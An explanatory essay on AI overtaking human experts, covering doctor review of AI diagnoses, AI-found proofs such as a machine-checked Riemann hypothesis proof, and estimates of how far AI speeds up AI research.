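Having a doctor review every case makes sense while the AI is clearly worse than the doctor. Once the AI is better than that, it matters how the review is arranged. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT made a diagnosis and doctors then gave a second opinion. Together they did better than either the doctors or ChatGPT alone. When the doctors went first and ChatGPT gave the second opinion, the results were worse than ChatGPT's alone. This is an exception to the general pattern, so a hospital would be wise to test its own arrangement before relying on it.

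In a second design, the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a doctor. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for detecting cloudy areas in the lungs, valuing a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost everything. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate division made fewer costly errors than radiologists reading every case, and saved about half of their time.

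Nobody tried this division in clinical practice, and radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were getting only difficult cases. The division also depends on the AI's confidence being accurate, because doctors don't see the cases where it is confident but wrong. Better AI should reduce the share of cases that doctors handle, just as better chess programs reduced the human partner's contribution.

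The AI can also decide every case alone, with doctors auditing a sample afterwards. Audits don't turn right answers into wrong ones, because the auditor looks for patterns and doesn't change individual decisions. They find common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. If the AI makes a dangerous error in one case per thousand, specialists who recheck 1,000 random cases have a 37% chance of seeing none (0.999^1000). The specialists also have to recognize an error when they see it, which becomes harder once the AI is better than they are. Audits then have to rely more on what later happened to the patients.

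In the last design, the doctor decides first and the AI then points out possible mistakes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics that used AI to comment on clinicians' notes in 2024. In 118 cases, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was absent from the final version. But the AI made harmful suggestions in 115 cases, and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of cases. This design keeps doctors thinking for themselves, but patients benefit from the AI only when the doctor accepts its suggestions.

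### Is there still a case for a human reviewer?

In August 2026, *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and others. It argues that AI alone will soon outperform doctors using AI at five tasks, including diagnosis and the management of chronic disease, and that doctors who step in to correct it are likely to make care worse. Neal Khosla, one of its authors, runs a company that provides virtual primary care (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). Doctors' organisations, which have an obvious interest of their own, disagree. The American Medical Association insists that doctors must remain central to care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). In October it joined five specialty societies in objecting to claims that AI is better informed than doctors (Littrell,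 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*).

The best argument for keeping doctors involved is that they have information the AI lacks, but this supports giving the AI more information as much as it supports giving the doctor a veto. Clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy, and the Boston doctors' plans were more practical. Parsons points out in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* that a diagnosis often leaves several reasonable treatments, and the best one depends on the patient. For example, two 68-year-old men with the same early prostate cancer may need different care. Language models can now use clinical history, which CheXpert was not given. A doctor can examine the patient, ask what matters to them and record the answers without overruling the diagnosis.

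Rare failures are dangerous. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that across 31 language models tested on real consultation cases, the share of cases with potential for severe harm was as high as 22.2%. A reviewer may not catch these failures, and in the Kenyan clinics more than half of the harmful suggestions got through. A reviewer who steps in only for glaring errors, such as a drug the patient is allergic to, is more likely to help. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time, and this reviewer corrects a fifth of its errors but makes two in every thousand right answers wrong. Review then raises accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, whereas the more active reviewer in the table above lowers it by almost nine.

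Responsibility is mostly a legal argument for having a doctor check the AI. Epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that American payment rules have no category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability assume a supervising human. Patients need someone to answer for mistakes, but a hospital or a manufacturer could also be liable. A doctor's signature doesn't make a diagnosis safer if the doctor can't tell when it is wrong. In Garicano's model, requiring a person in every case keeps income with people. The same rule may make diagnoses less accurate once the AI is better than the reviewer.

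### Loss of skill

Even if AI stopped improving, the doctors who check it could fall behind by getting worse. Budzyń and co-authors (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. Something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, so the drop is a warning sign but doesn't prove that using AI made the doctors worse.

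Working with AI does not always have this effect. The support agents who had used their tool for three months were still faster when it was down. They had many good examples to learn from, while a doctor whose AI marks suspicious spots may search less carefully.

When doctors lose skill, review also stops helping at a lower level of AI accuracy. If the reviewer in the table above went from correcting half of the AI's wrong answers to correcting 30%, review would start to do harm when the AI was right 75% of the time, instead of 83%. The doctor would also be less useful when the AI was unavailable or failed on a new disease or a new kind of scanner.

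Dividing cases by confidence may be especially hard on trainees, because the AI handles the easy cases they would have learned from. One remedy is to have doctors read a random sample of cases without AI and record their answers before seeing the AI's. This takes time, but the same readings can be used to audit the AI and identify which doctors are still better than it.

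## Mathematics, from competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Once an AI diagnoses better than the doctor who checks it, the doctor's corrections can do more harm than good. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a formal proof, even one that no person could have found or can follow. This is partly why AI could go from school competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis in sixteen months without people losing the ability to tell whether it was right.

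| When | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Solved competition problems for school pupils | Set and marked the problems |
| October 2025 | Found forgotten solutions in old papers | Noticed that the solutions were old |
| Winter 2025–26 | Proved a few minor open results | Chose problems, checked proofs |
| August 2026 | Solved ten long-standing problems | Wrote the papers, with AI's help |
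| October 2026 | Solved hundreds and wrote the papers | Chose the problems and wrote a prompt |
| November 2026 | Supplied the hardest steps of the Riemann proof | Chose the approach |

### School competitions and forgotten papers

In 2023 the leading AI models still struggled with arithmetic, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that nearly every leading model had reached that standard by early 2026.

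This only put AI level with the top school pupils. Contestants have about an hour and a half per problem. Whoever set the problem already knows a solution, so another one is worth little. An open problem can take years, and nobody knows in advance whether existing methods are enough to solve it.

The first claim to have gone further was a mistake. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand conjectures, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to SoylentNews, because "open" on the site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. Finding the solutions was still useful, since papers on the same question are often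 scattered across fields that use different terms. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought then that AI's most immediate use in mathematics was saving time on tasks like this.

Original proofs followed within months. In December 2025 the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, using techniques from a different part of algebraic geometry than the usual ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes how Schmitt's paper labelled every paragraph as written by a person or by AI. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reports that AI tools had helped to settle about 100 Erdős problems by February 2026, at first by finding existing solutions, but in at least two cases by constructing a new proof.

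These were not the hardest problems available, and many were within reach of anyone who gave them some attention. Bloom had already marked 111 of them as solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025 (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) judged that none of the AI results was a world-beating breakthrough, though some were good enough for professional journals.

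At this stage AI was about as good as a junior researcher. Abhishek Saha, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, compared the best models to "a solid and indefatigable PhD student". He spent a day using one for routine work that would previously have taken weeks. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes Saha as saying he feels more like a conductor and less like the whole orchestra.

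### A summer of counterexamples

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it arguably the best-known problem in its field. A week later, human researchers adapted the method to disprove another major conjecture. In July a mathematician at Anthropic reported that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more conjectures resolved that month, one of them 153 years old.

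Each of the four results disproved a conjecture, so one could reasonably suspect that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample refutes a general claim and is often easy to check, which suits a system that can search quickly and without tiring.

On August 1 OpenAI published solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reports that the computing needed to find them would have cost about $2,000 in total at the company's list prices, and that people then wrote up the arguments with the model's help. In September the company announced that its agents had settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The agents showed that the standard equations for moving fluids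 can break down, giving infinite speeds.

### Hundreds of results, mostly from one prompt

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company had given one unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with the same prompt, which told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open". Each solution took about three hours' worth of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000.

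OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 234, or 6% of those the model attempted. Such a low success rate is acceptable in best-attempt work as long as something can identify the successes. A computer had done this for part of the release. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported machine-checked proofs for 127 problems, and Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, none of which had a machine-checked proof, and repaired 14 others.

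One of the 372 was the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot. It concerns long lists of constraints that each link two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard even to tell a list where almost all the constraints can hold together from one where almost none can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The conjecture also affects more practical problems, such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The best known fast method guarantees 87.8% of the maximum, and if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

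The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages in which Moshkovitz called the AI's construction "alien craziness" and said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI's help. To learn what a central part of the proof achieved, Moshkovitz had to ask OpenAI's model, which pieced the answer together from claims throughout the paper. The proof had passed a computer check, but Aaronson thought people understood almost none of the 372 results when they came out.

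The same model also proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said this proof would have earned a person an instant Fields Medal. It was one of the few cases in which the model needed more than the standard prompt.

Three weeks later AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had used as a starting assumption. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26 with a machine-checked proof, and researchers found simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm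 for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

In the new algorithms, the exponent grows more slowly than n. If it grew like √n, for instance, a problem with 10,000 variables would take about 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. That is still far too many to carry out, and the algorithms don't settle whether P equals NP. But many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard.

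### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which for large enough s is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend it to other complex numbers. It equals zero at the negative even integers, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to a number x, and the hypothesis implies that, for x of at least 2,657,

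error < √x · ln x / (8π)

The formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion. The hypothesis implies that this prediction is off by less than about 1.1 million, and the actual error is 38,262.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with an internal version of Claude. Alpöge had been planning for the problem since student days. A timeline that Claude compiled covers just under six weeks, from October 6 to November 16.

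Alpöge's starting point was a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The idea is to build a polynomial that is zero many times over at every point one wants to count. If its degree is d and it has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N points, then

N × m ≤ d

so a high multiplicity forces N to be small. The usual test for multiplicity is to take derivatives, which is possible with polynomials but not with whole numbers. The new proof replaces multiplicity with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts.

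Reports differ on who thought of the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the substitute and Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) says Alpöge steered the work towards the right setting and Claude supplied the chain. In both versions, Alpöge chose the direction and Claude took the decisive technical step. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also warned that the note's account of Claude's part, which was based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

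All of this comes from an Anthropic employee who published the day after the company's shares began trading. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied any commercial motive. The company's interest is a reason for caution about how much of the credit belongs to Claude, but not about whether the proof is correct, which anyone with a computer can check.

The Riemann proof therefore involved more human direction than Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or than most of OpenAI's October results. We don't know whether Claude needed the help, because nobody has published a comparable attempt by the same model without a mathematician guiding it.

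### How a computer certified 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean breaks a proof into elementary steps, and a fairly small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results already accepted. This check requires no understanding of the proof's strategy, and it is the same whether the author was a student, a Fields medallist or an AI. A person who trusts the kernel, the axioms and the wording of the theorem can therefore trust the result, however far the proof is beyond their own ability.

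Unlike the medical reviewers, a sound kernel rejects every faulty formal proof and doesn't reject a correct one because it looks strange, so its checks stay just as useful as the AI improves.

The volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, certified the proof in a day. They had to answer several separate questions:

- **Does the code work?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) confirmed this for all 175,187 modules, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).
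- **Is it the right theorem?** Two independent tools confirmed that the statement matched the version of the Riemann hypothesis that Mathlib already contained.
- **Does the proof assume anything extra?** Sutherland found that its five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- **Could the checker be wrong?** The volunteers ran several other checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. They used an export of the proof that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains.

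The certified files also prove the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta.

On the day of the release, a self-described physics graduate student announced a potentially fatal flaw, and large social media accounts spread the claim even after the certification. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) tells the story and notes that experts think everything has held up. An objection to a paper written in English can lead to months of argument, but here a critic would have to show that the theorem's wording is wrong or that several independent checkers made the same mistake.

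On November 25 Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues, again with Claude, published a 76,000-line version of the proof, 99.6% shorter than the original. They also wrote a more readable version of about 300,000 lines, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Both the original and the 76,000-line version passed independent checks, so the original's length was due more to how the AI had written the proof than to how hard the theorem is.

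### What a proof checker leaves to people

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that the statement matches the intended problem. Translation errors are easy to make, partly because Lean has its own conventions. For instance, when it subtracts counting numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0. At the end of November, volunteers using the website Left to Solve reported that their AI agents had solved 2,616 open problems, many of them from an encyclopedia of number sequences. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* points out that some of the solutions were valid proofs of wrongly stated questions.

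The risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because people had added the statement to Mathlib before there was a proof to judge. It was larger for the October release. Four days after that release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

People also have to examine what a proof assumes. On November 29 the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the Riemann result to a wider class of functions. A check showed that the code works and depends on exactly three outside results, which the company had declared as assumptions. Someone still has to compare these assumptions with the published theorems they stand for.

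A correct proof may also teach people nothing. The Fields medallist James Maynard was "super excited" that someone had settled the Riemann hypothesis but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Understanding also has practical value. People could adapt the method for the unit distance problem within a week because they understood it. Aaronson expects mathematicians to find new uses for the ideas in all 372 October results once they understand them, but adds that AI could do this work too, if people are happy to let it. Human understanding would then matter mainly to people who want to direct the research or who value knowing why something is true.

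Finally, a checker can't judge whether a problem is worth solving. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that good conjectures are limited and that mathematicians come up with new ones while struggling with old ones, so the supply could run out if AI skips the struggle. This worry is serious, but it assumes that AI won't pose good questions itself. By April 2026, Quanta Magazine had reported cases in which AI formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with little human help. A professor writing in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* doubts that current AI would have asked the questions behind compressed sensing, the mathematics that made MRI scans much faster. Nobody has tested this, and AI's record of solving known problems is not evidence either way.

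### Counting the problems

Famous examples can mislead, so a list compiled without regard to what AI had solved is a better starting point. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks problems by how often research papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent annual rate was about sixteen times that.

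The ranking measures how much mathematicians talk about a problem, not how hard or important it is. The count also doesn't measure what AI can do alone, since people worked closely with it on some of the problems. But neither limitation is nearly enough to explain a jump of this size.

The same analysis tested the suspicion from the summer that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues also found that about a fifth of the results in OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372, were counterexamples. Some of the same results probably appear in both sets, so the two figures are not independent, but they show that the pattern of May to July did not last.

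ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to compare pairs of problems by importance. OpenAI's October release included claimed proofs for 90 of the list's top 500. A list based on what people write about is a better test, because here AI is judging which problems matter as well as solving them.

### What mathematicians do now, and how they disagree

Much of the new work consists of making AI's results understandable. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published an explanation of the Riemann proof in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but can't be very large. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by a million but smaller than a million must be zero. Others have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages in ordinary mathematical language, largely with AI's help. Леви reports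 in *Математика с ИИ ускорилась* that researchers have started a project on Tao's blog to turn the machine proof into text that people can follow.

The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some researchers no longer end their papers with open conjectures, in case AI companies' programs collect them, and that some publish early so that AI doesn't get there first. In Garicano's terms, solutions have become plentiful and good unpublished questions are now scarce, so a mathematician who has one has a reason to keep it secret. Such secrecy is bad for the field, though it may be sensible for the individual.

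The October release divided mathematicians. In Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, said that OpenAI had annihilated his field of research. In the same article, Matt Zaremsky, whose group had worked on one conjecture for four years, compared the group to archaeologists who were slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton when a rich company dynamited the site and handed them the bones. Others were more impressed than upset. Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that a favourite trick of his had turned up in the AI's solutions to two completely different problems, and he called the solutions deeply creative.

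Mathematicians also disagree about what AI companies should do. In September, 28 Fields medallists published a letter objecting to the use of open problems as tests for new models, because this can close a line of research without producing new techniques or questions. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* reports that after the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and Tao shared its statement. Peter Woit complained in the blog post *Slopocalypse* that OpenAI had "carpet-bombed" mathematics to collect credit for solutions, when what matters is new understanding.

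Aaronson agrees that mathematicians should press the companies to behave better, but calls it untenable to ask the companies not to solve open problems. Anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, and a ban would soon be unenforceable because ordinary subscribers will have the same abilities. Left to Solve showed seven weeks later that Aaronson is right about enforcement. The critics have a better point about how companies release results. OpenAI's model could have helped to write a readable proof, which would have been much more useful to Moshkovitz than the one OpenAI published.

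Professional Go players can keep competing with each other, but a theorem needs only one proof, as *Quantifying the mathocalypse* points out, so a mathematician who proves it second gets little credit. Young mathematicians have the most to lose from this. In July, many of the 20 or so mathematicians interviewed by Understanding AI were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work. In an MIT survey published on October 29, three weeks before the Riemann proof, about 70% of 268 early-career mathematicians said they had become less likely to continue in mathematics since mid-July, and only 9% saw a brighter future, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. The two groups are too different to compare directly, but the survey itself asked about change since mid-July.

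### Too many papers to review

AI produces results faster than people can assess them. Levi reports that by November 30 the Lean community had confirmed only one of at least 12 recent claimed proofs. The Riemann hypothesis attracted dozens of volunteers in a day because it was famous, and a minor theorem can't be expected to attract as many.

The strain showed early at arXiv, where researchers in mathematics, physics, computer science and other fields post papers before publication. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". The limit was a stopgap that couldn't hold down the total if more people submitted, and submissions rose again in October to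 a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

Proof checkers help little here, because most of these papers contain no formal proof and many are not about mathematics. Even if every theorem came with a proof verified in Lean, moderators would still have to decide which correct results are worth a reader's time.

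## AI research, from typical engineer to best researcher

Checking a formal proof takes a computer little work, so a company can let thousands of attempts at a theorem fail. Failed attempts use more compute in AI research, because researchers usually have to train a model with an idea to find out whether the idea improves it, and every such experiment leaves less compute for other ideas. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now hand much of this work to AI, partly so that each model can help them build the next. How much faster this makes them depends on whether the AI can replace a typical engineer or their best researcher.

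### Why extra engineers run out of experiments

Suppose a company's engineers can prepare L experiments a month, its compute is enough to run C, and each experiment adds T units of progress on average. As a rough approximation,

progress = T × min(L, C)

Hiring more engineers or coding faster raises L, but raising L stops helping once it reaches C. T depends on research taste. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes research taste as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

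Take 20 engineers who each prepare four experiments a month, with enough compute for 100.

| Company | Prepared | Run | Progress per experiment | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical taste | 80 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Typical taste, coding ten times as fast | 800 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Top taste | 80 | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Top taste, coding ten times as fast | 800 | 100 | 4 | 400 |

Coding ten times as fast adds only a quarter to progress, because the company has enough compute to run only 100 of the 800 experiments. Better taste quadruples progress. With typical taste, the company would need compute for 400 experiments to match the last row. In the formula for repeated attempts, compute limits the number of tries, so the chance that each one succeeds matters most.

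The factor of 4 is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much more the best researcher at a leading AI company gets out of an experiment than the median researcher does. In mid-2026, its three forecasters estimated it at between about 4 and 4.35. The gap is modest compared with those in heavy-tailed fields, but the estimate is very uncertain. The AI Futures Project bases only some of its model's numbers on data and calls the rest intuitive guesses.

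In practice the limit is less strict than in the formula. Engineers with time to spare can catch bugs before they waste a run, or make the code more efficient so that more experiments fit in the same compute. They can also switch to research that needs less compute, which Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, expects companies to do once they have vast amounts of AI labour. Taste may also matter less for routine progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that much current progress comes from fairly unoriginal research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could still speed it up a lot.

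Compute does seem scarce, though. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and compute for experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for compute.

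### From Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher

The AI Futures Project uses two milestones that separate these kinds of ability. An Automated Coder can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. The forecasters' test is whether the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also choose and interpret experiments with the research taste of the best human researcher. It can fully automate AI research, making human researchers obsolete.

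In the table, an Automated Coder with typical taste moves the company from the first row to the second, and a Superhuman AI Researcher moves it to the last row. An AI can write code far better than any person without producing most of the possible gain.

The time between the two milestones depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves. A top-expert-dominating AI comes later still in the project's usual order. It must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, not only AI research.

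### Three imagined companies

Nobody has yet seen a company run entirely by AI researchers as good as the best human. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland suggest judging the effect of such a company by first imagining the opposite change. They compare three companies with the same total compute, equal to running 10 million H100s (a common AI chip) for a year.

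| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Nobody better than today's median researcher | Today's mix | Everyone about as good as today's best |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company with 200,000 copies of an AI that matches the best human researcher and works 50 times as fast.

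SlowCorp would presumably get much less done than NormalCorp, because its staff would have only a week to think of ideas, write the code, learn from the results and use a year's worth of compute. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and larger in the number of staff. If NormalCorp makes ten times as much progress as SlowCorp, then AutomatedCorp should make about ten times as much as NormalCorp, or more. Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would move at about 20 times NormalCorp's pace.

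This figure covers only progress in algorithms. Models also improve because companies train them with more compute, but AutomatedCorp has no more compute than NormalCorp, so its models would improve by a smaller factor overall.

The argument targets people who think that slower and weaker staff would cripple a company and that faster and better staff would hardly help it. They can believe both, but they need a reason to think that today's companies happen to be near the point where more labour stops being useful.

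### Are the two steps really alike?

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several possible reasons. One is that large teams waste effort on coordination and duplicated work, so the second 100,000 researchers add less than the first thousand. They allow for this by making the second increase in staff much larger than the first. If output grows with staff to the power of 0.7 at the lower end and only 0.3 at the upper end, the two increases are worth about the same:

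(4,000/800)^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and (200,000/4,000)^0.3 ≈ 3.2

Cutting the time available may also matter more than extending it by the same factor. People need days to get started on a project, so a year is probably worth more than 52 separate weeks. Fifty years could likewise be worth more than 50 separate years, but Greenblatt and Lifland accept that this benefit would be smaller than the harm from cutting a year to a week. They suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks instead.

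The objection about quality seems more serious. A few exceptional researchers may set the direction for everyone else, and SlowCorp loses them, while AutomatedCorp only gets more people like them. Suppose the best researchers, whose experiments are worth 4 each, already direct half of NormalCorp's compute, and people with typical taste direct the other half. The average experiment is then worth 2.5, and giving everyone top taste raises progress by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. Greenblatt and Lifland could have offset SlowCorp's loss by making AutomatedCorp's best researchers superhuman, but they thought the comparison would be easier to follow if it stayed within the human range.

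Others may object that labour and compute have to grow together, like water and land on a wheat farm. With a hundredth of the water, a farmer would harvest far less, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. Companies presumably hire until another dollar spent on staff is worth about as much as another dollar spent on chips, so NormalCorp should already have roughly the right mix. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that compute for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years or so before 2025 and the field kept advancing, so progress can't depend on keeping the mix within a narrow range. They add that companies can't, at any realistic price, hire researchers who are much better or much faster. Research has indeed worked with far more labour per chip than today. But the best models were tiny then, so researchers could learn a lot from tiny models, and results at that scale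 may not carry over to today's largest ones.

A sceptic could also argue that companies already choose nearly the best experiments their compute allows. In reply, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. The same argument could lead the aliens to conclude, wrongly, that human-level researchers would hardly help them. Without evidence about where the limit lies, we have no more reason than the aliens to think we have reached it.

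The comparison also assumes that AI researchers are as varied as human ones, but copies of one model tend to share blind spots. The argument makes it hard to believe that automation at the level of the best researcher would have only a small effect. It supports a factor of 20 much less strongly, because the factor of ten for SlowCorp is a guess.

### How much AI has sped up research so far

Developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up are unreliable. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. In newer data from METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks these figures are too low, because developers who expected a lot of help from AI were less willing to take part and risk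 having to work without it.

Companies' own staff report much larger gains. In Anthropic's surveys, the average estimate of how much AI sped up coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in the seven months to April 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by autumn, employees with access to the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a more objective measure, the amount of code the typical engineer added per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

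In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was low. It judged the survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions, their framing, and people's tendency to answer such questions inaccurately. These problems can bias the estimates in either direction.

The best evidence on a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup.

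Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before (1 + 0.2 × 0.9), so AI itself multiplied the pace by about 1.6.

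Employees' estimates of 12 times and METR's estimate of about 2 times may both be partly right. If AI makes a share f of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/12)

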